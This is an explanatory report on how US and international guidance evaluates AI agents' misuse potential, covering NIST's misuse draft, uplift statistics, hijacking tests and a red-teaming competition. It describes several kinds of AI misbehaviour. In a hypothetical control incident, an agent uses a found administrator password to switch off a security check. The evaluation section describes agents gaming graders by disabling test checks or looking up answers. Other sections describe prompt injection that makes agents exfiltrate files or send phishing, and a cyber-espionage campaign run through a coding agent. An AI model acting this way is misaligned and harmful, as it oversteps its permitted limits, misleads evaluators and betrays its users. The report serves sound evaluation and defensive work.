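# Government guidance on evaluating the misuse potential of AI agents: the United States and international efforts compared

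## What does it mean to evaluate an AI agent's potential for misuse?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, taking actions through tools. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, sort mail and search their own networks for security flaws. The same abilities can help someone break into those networks or defraud those customers. Evaluating an agent's potential for misuse means estimating how much harm a person could deliberately do with it. Governments in North America, Europe and Asia have begun to tell companies how to make that estimate, mostly through voluntary guidance.

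### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone puts it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. For example, suppose an employee asks an office agent with access to the company's email and code why last night's software build failed. The scaffold sends the model the question and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to open the build log, and the scaffold opens the log and returns its contents as text. The model then requests a source file, proposes a change and has the scaffold run the tests, repeating the process until the tests pass or the loop ends without a fix. Because the model can act on the computer only through the scaffold, the scaffold's tools and permissions set the limits of what the agent can damage.

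In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adopted much the same definition. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines agents as systems that "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal", typically a model plus scaffolding software, and sometimes several sub-agents working together.

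Up to three organisations make and run an AI agent. The developer trains the underlying model. The agent builder adapts the model or puts it in a scaffold to make a product. The deployer uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to users. One company can fill all three roles, but the developer often tests a model without knowing which tools someone will later attach to it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the main US draft on misuse, addresses developers first, but it notes that a finished system can inherit risks from the model and that later design decisions change those risks.

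AI agents add to the risk of misuse because they can carry out steps as well as give advice. Someone who gets a plan from a chatbot still has to install the software, type the commands, make sense of the error messages and keep going for days. That work has held back people with bad intentions and little skill, and an agent takes over part of it. A question-and-answer test doesn't measure this, so evaluators have to watch the agent attempt whole tasks with the tools a real attacker would give it.

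### Misuse, hijacking and control incidents

Discussions of dangerous agents often run together three problems that call for different tests. The office agent can serve as the example for each.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, an employee might tell an AI agent to send customers false bank details so that their payments go to his own account. The agent would be doing what its user wants, but the user would be committing a crime. The U.S. AI Safety Institute limited its draft guidance to deliberate harm and left out accidents. Its examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and the production of child sexual abuse material.

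An agent can also be misused when the employee using it is honest. Suppose she asks for a summary of the day's mail, and one message, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward the company's source code to an outside address. The model receives both her request and the stranger's message as text, and may act on both. This is agent hijacking, in which an outsider's hidden instructions make an agent act against the person it works for. The usual technique is called prompt injection.

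A control incident can occur without anyone intending harm. Suppose an employee asks an agent to get a failed build working. The agent discovers that a security check is blocking the build, finds an administrator's password in an old email, logs in and switches the check off. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits an operator has placed on an agent, where "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed them. A footnote excludes hijacking by prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a planted message is following instructions. The agencies also distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the harm, which may be an unauthorised payment or a message to an outsider,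 without any break-in.

To test for misuse, evaluators pose as a malicious user and check whether the agent refuses and whether anyone notices. To test for hijacking, they plant messages where the agent will read them. To test for control incidents, they assign a legitimate task that has a forbidden shortcut. Good results on one of these tests are little evidence of good results on the others. An agent that refuses every request for malicious software may still forward a file when a planted message contains an instruction to do so, because forwarding files is an ordinary task.

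The distinction between misuse and hijacking is small, since whoever plants the message is also using an AI system to do harm. But in a hijacking, the person who owns or uses the agent is the victim and wants its protections to work, whereas a malicious user will spend time and money trying to defeat them.

### What an evaluator can measure

Evaluators can measure what an agent is able to do, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do.

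Capability tests set the agent tasks that resemble parts of an attack, such as finding a flaw in a practice network, and count how many it completes. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. A model that fails with a crude scaffold and ten minutes may succeed with better tools and a day, and a determined attacker will supply both, so weak elicitation makes an agent look safer than it is. Tests can also overstate the danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that inexpensive early benchmarks can suggest a danger that more realistic testing does not confirm, and that success at one task may be poor evidence about another that looks related.

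A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as refusals, filters, account checks or monitoring. Evaluators test safeguards by red-teaming, which means acting as attackers. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute described safeguards as often brittle, because a model that refused a harmful request would often comply once someone reworded it. The institute also knew of few techniques for judging whether safeguards were adequate under real conditions. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are a harder case because an attacker with a copy can remove many of the protections. Evaluators can then measure mostly what the model is capable of.

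Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Evaluators trying to measure it usually call it "uplift". In the simplest design, two groups attempt the same task, one with AI and one without. If 2 out of 20 people succeed without AI and 9 out of 20 succeed with it, the uplift is 35 percentage points, from 10% to 45%. Official US advice on such studies is still at an early stage. NIST's testing centre asked for public comment on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026.

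A good argument for measuring risk this way is that a high capability score can overstate the danger. Attackers may already have tools that serve them better than a model does. Many harms also require materials, equipment or distribution that no model supplies, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out that controls on dangerous materials may do much more to determine the real risk.

The measured uplift depends on what "without it" means. The uplift may be large if the baseline is having no AI at all, but if the baseline includes all the agent's competitors, each new release adds almost nothing to the last. Many such small additions can amount to a great deal without any single evaluation showing it. Agents make the comparison even harder because much of what they provide is labour. A fair baseline would therefore have to include what an attacker could get by hiring people, and the institute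 conceded that evaluators may be unable to simulate the time, resources and expertise that a real attacker has.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its coding agent, Claude Code. It reported that November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), that a group had used the agent to target roughly thirty organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state.

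The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. At its peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace no human team could match. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and the authorities. The company believed the operation was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

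The case is strong evidence that by 2025 an agent could perform most of the steps in a real intrusion, though it made mistakes. Claude sometimes invented login credentials or reported public information as secret. The safeguards had mixed results. The attackers got Claude to cooperate despite its training, but Anthropic's monitoring caught them after they had done some of the damage.

The case is weaker evidence of marginal risk than the 80–90% figure might make it seem. That figure is the share of the work the AI did, and a well-funded state group might have attacked the same thirty targets by hand, with more staff and time. A group without such resources could gain much more from using AI.

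Anthropic's later findings suggest the same. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Freely available software now reproduces much of the scaffold, so attackers can build their own agents. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which carry additional safeguards; the attackers had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models could miss operations like these.

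### What force the guidance has

Governments put their expectations into several kinds of document, and the practical difference lies in what happens to a company that ignores them.

A draft guideline is not binding. An agency publishes it to collect objections and may then rewrite or drop it. NIST AI 800-1, the January 2025 draft on misuse, was a second public draft. A final guideline states the agency's settled view but can be just as voluntary, like the ten practices in the October 2026 document on control incidents. Such guidelines gain force when others adopt them, for example when a government department writes one into a purchase contract.

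In September 2026 the heads of leading US AI companies signed a voluntary pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, agreeing to keep internal controls on their systems and bring in external auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the pledge mentions no penalty for a company that breaks it, and that signatories can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that six weeks after the signing, the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance.

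An executive order is a directive from the president to officials of the executive branch, and it affects companies mainly through what those officials then do. For example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A later president can revoke an order. The misuse draft was based partly on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in the month the draft came out, and partly on the National AI Initiative Act, which only Congress can repeal.

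That act is a statute, a law passed by a legislature. Statutes can impose duties directly on companies and set penalties for breaching them, though many do neither, and some only create programmes or define terms. A code of practice falls between a statute and a guideline. It details how a company can meet a legal duty, and a company that declines to sign it must still meet that duty. The European Union uses a statute and a code of practice together for the most capable AI models.

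### "Super intelligence" and the centre's three names

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), federal agencies are to write "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

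The new term, "super intelligence", applies regardless of how capable a system is. For the purposes of the order, it has the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans define. This would include a spam filter. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the official usage more aspirational than accurate. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November, and any change to the statutes would need an act of Congress.

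The government's AI testing centre, part of NIST, has had three names, so anyone looking for its guidance has to search under all three. It published the misuse draft as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

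## What does the main US draft on misuse risk ask evaluators to do?

The main US guidance on misuse is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second, much longer one in January 2025. NIST appears never to have issued a final version. The second draft is still useful because it covers evaluation from the first guesses about who might attack to the decision on release. Its appendix on cyber misuse also gives fairly specific advice on testing agents.

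### Scope and objectives

The draft defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many different contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model that meets this definition is still covered if its safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request. The definition excludes smaller, specialised models, although the U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that people can misuse many of those too. The guidance applies only to marginal risk.

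The institute set seven objectives for companies:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage those risks.
3. Protect the model from theft and other unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk.
5. Put safeguards in place and decide whether and how to release the model.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

For each objective, the draft lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of records that could serve as evidence. The guidance is voluntary. A company can use its own methods instead, and the institute suggests that the company document why they work at least as well.

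### Identifying threats

The institute asks developers to start before they train a model. Because they can't test the model yet, they look at models already in use that probably have similar abilities, which the institute calls proxy models. They collect evidence of how people have misused these models and how well the safeguards worked. If the forecast based on this evidence is uncertain, the institute suggests testing more often during training.

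The developer then writes threat profiles. Each one names an attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and the tasks where the model would help. For example, a small ransomware gang has to pick a victim, get someone there to open an email, move through the network, encrypt the files and collect the ransom. A model might save the gang days of work on the email and the network but not help it collect the ransom. A state intelligence service would use the same model differently, so it needs a separate profile.

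In Appendix E, on cyber misuse, the institute described three ways a model could ease an attacker's bottlenecks. Automation lets an attacker carry out more attacks with the same staff. Attainment raises the share of attacks that succeed, for example by making an expensive technique available to the attacker. Accessibility lets people carry out attacks who otherwise could not. The institute also suggested identifying potential victims who are currently not worth an expert's time, since cheap automation could make attacking them profitable.

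The institute addressed agents by advising developers to consider combinations of abilities that would let a model carry out an entire attack by itself, as well as single valuable abilities. Combinations matter because a model that looks unremarkable at each step can still be dangerous if it can move from one step to the next without help.

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given the tools attackers already have and the obstacles they would still face.

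### Setting limits in advance

A company will find it harder to explain away a bad result if it decides before testing what result would be unacceptable. In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute explicitly asked developers to do this by defining a risk threshold for each threat profile, and to publish or share the thresholds as evidence.

The second draft drops that practice. It instead asks developers to match each worrying ability they expect with the safeguards it would require, and to write down why those safeguards should be enough. Developers also plan what to do if later measurements show that the safeguards are not enough. The remaining limit is the company's own "risk tolerance", for which the institute gave no figure.

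The change was reasonable to the extent that, as the institute acknowledged, experts had not agreed on how to model cyber risk, so a numerical threshold could have suggested more precision than anyone had. But a promise of adequate safeguards is easier to interpret loosely than a number. Two companies could get the same result from similar models and both follow the draft, even if one released its model and the other did not.

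### Measuring capabilities

The institute recommends testing the model during training, after training, and once it is part of a larger system. Evaluators can begin with cheap automated tests, mainly to rule out danger. If a model can't find security flaws in short snippets of code, it is unlikely to find them in a large program, so a harder test may be unnecessary. If it can, or if the result is unclear, the evaluators move on to slower, more realistic tests.

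This saves less work as models improve, because a test that every new model passes can't rule anything out. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the institute observed that the best models already matched human experts on many of the easier tasks.

Appendix C is a catalogue of test designs, which the institute classified by five features.

| Feature | Options in Appendix C |
|---|---|
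| Environment | Questions and answers; questions with tools; a computer environment; interaction with people; physical equipment; a simulation |
| Grading | A known right answer; judgement against a rubric; the effect on the environment, such as whether software passes its tests |
| Who does the task | An AI system alone; a person using an AI system |
| Conclusion | How well the model does at a realistic task; how it compares with another model or with people |
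| Closeness to misuse | Nearly the same task; a safe substitute; one step of the task; a task needing similar skills; an easier task |

Evaluators often have to give up some realism for safety. An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system closely resembles the crime. An equally realistic test in biology would be far too dangerous, so evaluators might instead test whether a model can help someone make a harmless organism with similar technical properties. They can also test only the hardest step of a task. If the model fails, that is good evidence that the whole task is out of reach, but if it succeeds, evaluators still don't know whether it can help with the other steps.

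Appendix C covers AI agents, though it doesn't use the word "agent". In its "computer environment" tests, a model gets a task, a command line, a text editor and other ordinary utilities, effectively a simple scaffold. The appendix also describes a "fully autonomous system", which completes a test without human help. The institute also noted that adding tools to a question-and-answer test may better reflect real performance. But the table has no entry for how long an agent should run, what permissions it should have, or what several agents could do together.

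### Testing agents for cyber misuse

Appendix E is more specific. One common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag, within a set number of messages. Scoring is automatic, since the agent either submits the flag or doesn't.

Most of the advice on agents concerns elicitation. Evaluators start with practice tasks that resemble the test. They try different prompts and scaffolds, read the transcripts to see why the agent failed, and fix what they can. They then use the scaffold that does best on the practice tasks in the real test. Because the practice tasks are separate from the test, evaluators can't tune the scaffold to the test answers.

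The institute suggested giving the agent whatever tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, a web browser and a decompiler, which turns finished software back into something like its source code. If an agent fails for lack of a debugger, the evaluators learn little about the model. Evaluators should tell the agent at the start which tools it has, and if the transcripts show it trying to use a missing tool, they can install that tool before the next run.

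The number of attempts also matters. The institute noted that for tasks where each answer can be checked, such as finding software flaws, evaluators can run the agent several times and count the best result. For example, an agent that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. The 92% figure is relevant for an attacker who can make 50 attempts. The 5% figure is the better guide if the target is closely monitored and the attacker might get only one attempt before the defenders notice. The institute therefore advised evaluators to consider how much an attacker would be willing to spend.

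An agent with internet access can also cheat by accident, because solutions to many published exercises are online. Private test material reduces this problem.

Even a careful evaluation may underestimate an agent, because attackers and security researchers will build scaffolds after release that the evaluators never thought of. The institute suggested estimating how much performance could still rise and adding that to the assessment, with a larger allowance for a model that differs greatly from its predecessors. It gave no formula for the allowance and said better methods were still needed.

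The appendix has nothing on teams of agents or on hijacking, which someone testing an agent would want to know about. It also gives no figures for how much time, how much money or how many attempts are enough, so two evaluators could follow its advice and report very different scores for the same model. The appendix is meant for deployers as well as developers and outside evaluators. But the main text directs agent builders and deployers mainly to the objectives on safeguards and monitoring, even though they choose the tools and permissions that a realistic capability test would need to include.

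### A marginal-risk calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new agent would help novices break into a practice company network. It recruits 120 people and randomly assigns them to two groups of 60. One group gets the agent, and the other gets tools attackers already have, in this case search engines, ordinary hacking software and last year's chatbot. Both groups have a week to try to break in.

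With the older tools, 12 of the 60 people succeed (20%), compared with 24 of the 60 with the agent (40%), so the agent's marginal effect is 20 percentage points. If the comparison group had worked without any of these tools, perhaps only 3 people would have succeeded, and the effect would have appeared to be 35 points. The extra 15 points don't belong in the marginal risk because attackers could get that help elsewhere.

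Chance also affects the result, since another 120 people would have produced slightly different numbers. The standard error of the difference measures how much:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 60 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 60) ≈ 0.082

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 20 ± 16 points, or 4 to 36. Suppose the developer had decided beforehand that an effect of 30 points would be unacceptable. The best estimate is well below 30, but the study can't rule out an effect of that size, though a larger study with the same success rates could.

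| People in each group | Successes with older tools | Successes with the agent | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 20 points | −8 to 48 points |
| 60 | 12 | 24 | 20 points | 4 to 36 points |
| 240 | 48 | 96 | 20 points | 12 to 28 points |

In Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised that uplift studies generally need clear error bounds and enough participants "to rule out concerning effect sizes". A very small study would often find "no significant difference", which a careless reader could take as a sign of safety. The Institute also recommended examining the top performers closely, because the average can be modest even when a few participants became very dangerous.

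Estimating harm takes a further step after measuring a higher success rate, and Appendix E gives a simple example. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, an operation that took 100 hours now takes 80, and the attacker can carry out 1.25 times as many operations in the same time. If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

Evaluators can combine the two calculations. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year with the older tools and 200 succeed. With the agent, they make 1,250 attempts and 40% succeed, which gives 500 successes, 300 more than before. The confidence interval for the success rate runs from 24% to 56%, so the increase could be anywhere from 100 to 500.

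That range still assumes that the practice network resembles real ones and that every attacker switches to the agent. The institute also warned against assuming a simple proportional increase. The increase could be smaller if the additional targets are harder to break into, or larger if cheaper attacks attract more attackers.

### Testing safeguards

Red-teaming is meant to show whether an attacker could get a model to do what capability tests show it can do when it doesn't refuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to give the red team a definite goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. For an agent, the goal might be to make it break into a practice network despite its safeguards. The team should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. If the team has less time or money than an attacker, the developer can compensate by making the task easier,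 for example by splitting it into parts or giving the team more access.

The goal also has to be at least as easy as the real crime, because failure at something harder would show very little about whether an attacker could commit the crime. If a capable red team fails at something easier, a similar attacker will probably fail at the crime too.

The institute suggested testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product. Results from the finished product are especially important for agents because an attacker can ask for several pieces of code that are harmful only in combination. A scaffold can automate splitting the task into these requests, and a filter that checks one request at a time may not flag any of them.

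The second draft is less strict than the first about who should do this work. In the first, from July 2024, the institute told developers to rely on outside experts who were meaningfully independent of them. The January 2025 draft lists independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing a team.

Cyber misuse is also hard to prevent, even with better red-teaming, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask for exactly the same thing. The institute accepted that developers might be unable to stop all such misuse without blocking legitimate work. It suggested combining refusals with user accounts, long-term monitoring and staged releases, in which trusted defenders get a model first. But it also pointed out that organisations are slow to install security fixes and that many old systems can no longer receive them, which limits how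 much early access helps defenders.

Developers still rely on much the same measures. GovAI's August 2026 review, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers five, all of which appear in the 2025 draft: filtering of training data, later training of the model, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release.

### Deciding on release

The developer then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Under the second draft, a developer that can't manage this risk adequately should consider changing or delaying the release. The first draft also mentioned cancelling the release. An appendix to the second draft still lists stopping development as a possible response to a significant risk, though the explanation there refers to delay.

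The institute suggested leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a model is released. The margin should be larger where the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. In the invented study, the interval extends to 36 points, above the limit of 30, so a cautious developer might recruit more participants, strengthen the safeguards or begin with a small group of vetted users. Releasing an open-weight model is harder to reverse, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The institute suggested that a developer could first offer such a model through its own service and watch how people use it.

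Under the draft, the developer judges its own evidence at every stage. The draft provides for outside evaluators and published reports, but nobody outside the company has to approve a release. After release, the developer looks for misuse, prepares for incidents and protects researchers who report problems in good faith. These steps can correct a mistaken decision about a model on the developer's own servers, where it can restrict access, but they do much less once other people have the model on their own computers.

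### Difficulties the institute acknowledged

The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed seven difficulties with managing misuse risk, including brittle safeguards and the gap between test scores and real harm. It acknowledged that a model's size and the computing power used to train it are imprecise guides to its capabilities, so the forecasts developers are supposed to make before training are less reliable. Developers also can't foresee every product that people will build on a general-purpose model, which is a particular problem for agents.

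Some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical to run. Others need specialists a company may not have, or information governments keep secret, especially about chemical and biological weapons. The institute suggested that companies work with government experts on those threats. It also conceded in a footnote that some of the seven objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with existing methods.

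These difficulties affect some fields more than others. Evaluators can build a realistic computer network and let an agent attack it without hurting anyone, so cyber tests can closely resemble real attacks. But in January 2025 the institute found few purpose-built tests that simulated whole networks and complete attacks, and tests of an agent's ability to deceive people were even less developed. Biological tests depend much more on substitutes and expert judgement, so their results deserve less confidence.

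Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, particularly appreciated how clearly the institute's first draft set out the challenges.

### Comments and changes

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In response, NIST added the catalogue of tests and the two appendices on particular kinds of misuse. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the advice for open-weight models and included more material for organisations other than developers. The announcement does not mention the removal of the risk thresholds.

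The institute also changed its guidance in a way that matters for agents. In the first draft, it asked evaluators to consider what an attacker could do by combining a model with other tools, and to reasonably optimise the systems they tested. In the second, it told them to maximise performance and named scaffolding as one way to do so.

In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to address multi-agent systems, where misuse can spread from one agent to others. The second draft does not cover these systems, and NIST did not mention them when it announced the changes. This is a gap because a test of one agent may miss harm that arises only when several agents divide up the work or pass instructions to each other.

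The center also asked for a way to report incidents after release, and the second draft partly meets this request. It advises companies to set up channels for employees and the public to report misuse, and to share verified reports with incident databases and other developers, but it doesn't create a central reporting system.

In its first recommendation on the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, asked that the objectives follow a product's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft keeps the seven objectives in much the same order and includes a diagram showing where each belongs in a model's life cycle. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

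### Is the draft still in force?

AI 800-1 was never binding, and its official standing is now unclear. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one part of its basis, on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft. The draft also rested on a statute and an October 2024 presidential memorandum. NIST updated the announcement on 4 February and kept the comment period open until 15 March. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, sent its comments on 14 March.

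As of early December 2026, there is no known public record of a final version, a formal withdrawal or an announced replacement of the draft. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the status as "processing consultation", with no entry after March. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), in an update dated March 2026, calls the draft an active initiative, but only as of August 2025.

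NIST's draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, may partly replace AI 800-1. It was published on 24 November 2026, and comments are open until 22 February 2027. The link to AI 800-1 is a guess based only on the numbering. Earlier that month, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) updated NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems as SP 2400-102. Previous editions were numbered AI 100-2, so by the same pattern SP 2400-801 would replace AI 800-1. Judging by its title, the new draft deals with uplift studies, which are a small part of what AI 800-1 covers.

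## What has the US standards institute published on testing agents since then?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* treats the user of an AI system as the possible attacker. Most of what NIST has published on agents since then concerns hijacking, in which the user is the victim. The institute (soon to be renamed CAISI) published its first tests of agent hijacking on 17 January 2025, two days after the second draft of the misuse guidance. Some of the methods in this later work also help with judging misuse, though NIST designed little of it for that purpose.

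### The hijacking tests of January 2025

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments on agents that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time was among the models most resistant to hijacking.

The tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In each scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, but something the agent reads while doing it, such as an email or a web page, contains an instruction to do something else. If the agent carries out the planted task, the hijacking has succeeded.

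CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding planted tasks with worse consequences. The new tasks included running a program from an untrusted source on the user's computer, sending the user's files in bulk to an outsider, and emailing phishing messages to people the user was about to meet. The agent often complied with all three.

The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. They developed these attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system a victim uses.

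An evaluator who had stopped at 11% could easily have concluded that the problem was nearly solved in the new model. The 81% figure is a lower bound, because a team with more time might have found more effective attacks. Both figures describe a model from 2024 and don't show how often attacks succeed against today's agents. But the reason for the gap still applies: any fixed set of attacks becomes a less reliable test once developers can prepare for it.

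CAISI also warned against relying on a single average. Across five planted tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time. One task was sending a harmless email to a stranger. Another was stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, which seldom worked but would do far more damage. Running a malicious script worked often and could enable many other attacks, so it arguably deserved the most attention.

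### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. When CAISI tried each of the five tasks 25 times, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

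With p at 10%, that gives 19% for two attempts, 41% for five and 93% for 25.

By this formula, five tasks that each succeeded 57% of the time would have a success rate of almost 100% after 25 attempts. CAISI's figure was only 80%, which makes sense if some tasks rarely succeeded. The invented rates below produce averages close to CAISI's.

| Planted task | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 25 |
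|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | about 100% |
| B | 90% | about 100% |
| C | 90% | about 100% |
| D | 10% | 93% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 79% |

Most of the increase comes from task D, which goes from unlikely to almost certain. Task E fails however often the attacker tries. The 22-point rise in the average doesn't show either result, so evaluators who repeat their attacks have even more reason to report each task separately.

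As in capability tests, the right figure depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices. Real attempts may also depend on one another. If an agent ignores a message for a systematic reason, it will probably ignore the same message again, so the attacker has to write a different one.

### The red-teaming competition

About a year later, CAISI published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an analysis of attacks by a much larger group of people. CAISI wrote it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, using data from a public competition to hijack agents that Gray Swan, an AI security company, had hosted. According to the analysis, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, which ran as coding agents, as agents that operate a computer, and as agents with other tools.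 The participants hijacked every model at least once.

That last finding shows that none of the 13 models was immune, but it is weak evidence of how safe each one was. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000. Even a model that failed on average only once in 5,000 attempts would then have had about a 98% chance of failing at least once.

Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. A company choosing a model for an agent therefore can't infer resistance to hijacking from general benchmark scores.

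CAISI and its partners also tested whether attacks written for one model worked on others. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten weaker models did not transfer as well to more robust ones. An evaluator with little time should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most robust models available, because resisting attacks written for weaker models is an easier test.

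### Agents that cheat on their tests

Hijacking tests can make an agent look safer than it is if the attacks are poor. Capability tests can also mislead by overstating an agent's ability, because it may score highly without the skill the test should measure. In late 2025 CAISI built an AI tool to search its past evaluation records for such cases. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have implemented it.

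They found two main kinds. In solution contamination, the agent comes across information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended.

| Benchmark | Intended task | How agents cheated | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find hidden flags in practice systems | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
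| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | Switched off checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a specified, publicly known flaw | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too small to change a conclusion, but the last one could. If an agent appeared to succeed in 20% of its runs on CVE-Bench, cheating at that rate would account for nearly a quarter of those successes.

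Cheating may also increase as models become more capable. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

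The word "cheating" can mislead someone assessing misuse, because a criminal doesn't care whether an agent follows the rules of an exercise. Crashing a server is itself an attack, but it only interrupts a service, whereas exploiting a flaw may let an intruder take data or control a machine. An evaluator who counts a crash as a successful exploit therefore records a more dangerous skill than the agent has shown. Similarly, an agent that finds a published walkthrough has shown very little about how it would do against a company for which no walkthrough exists.

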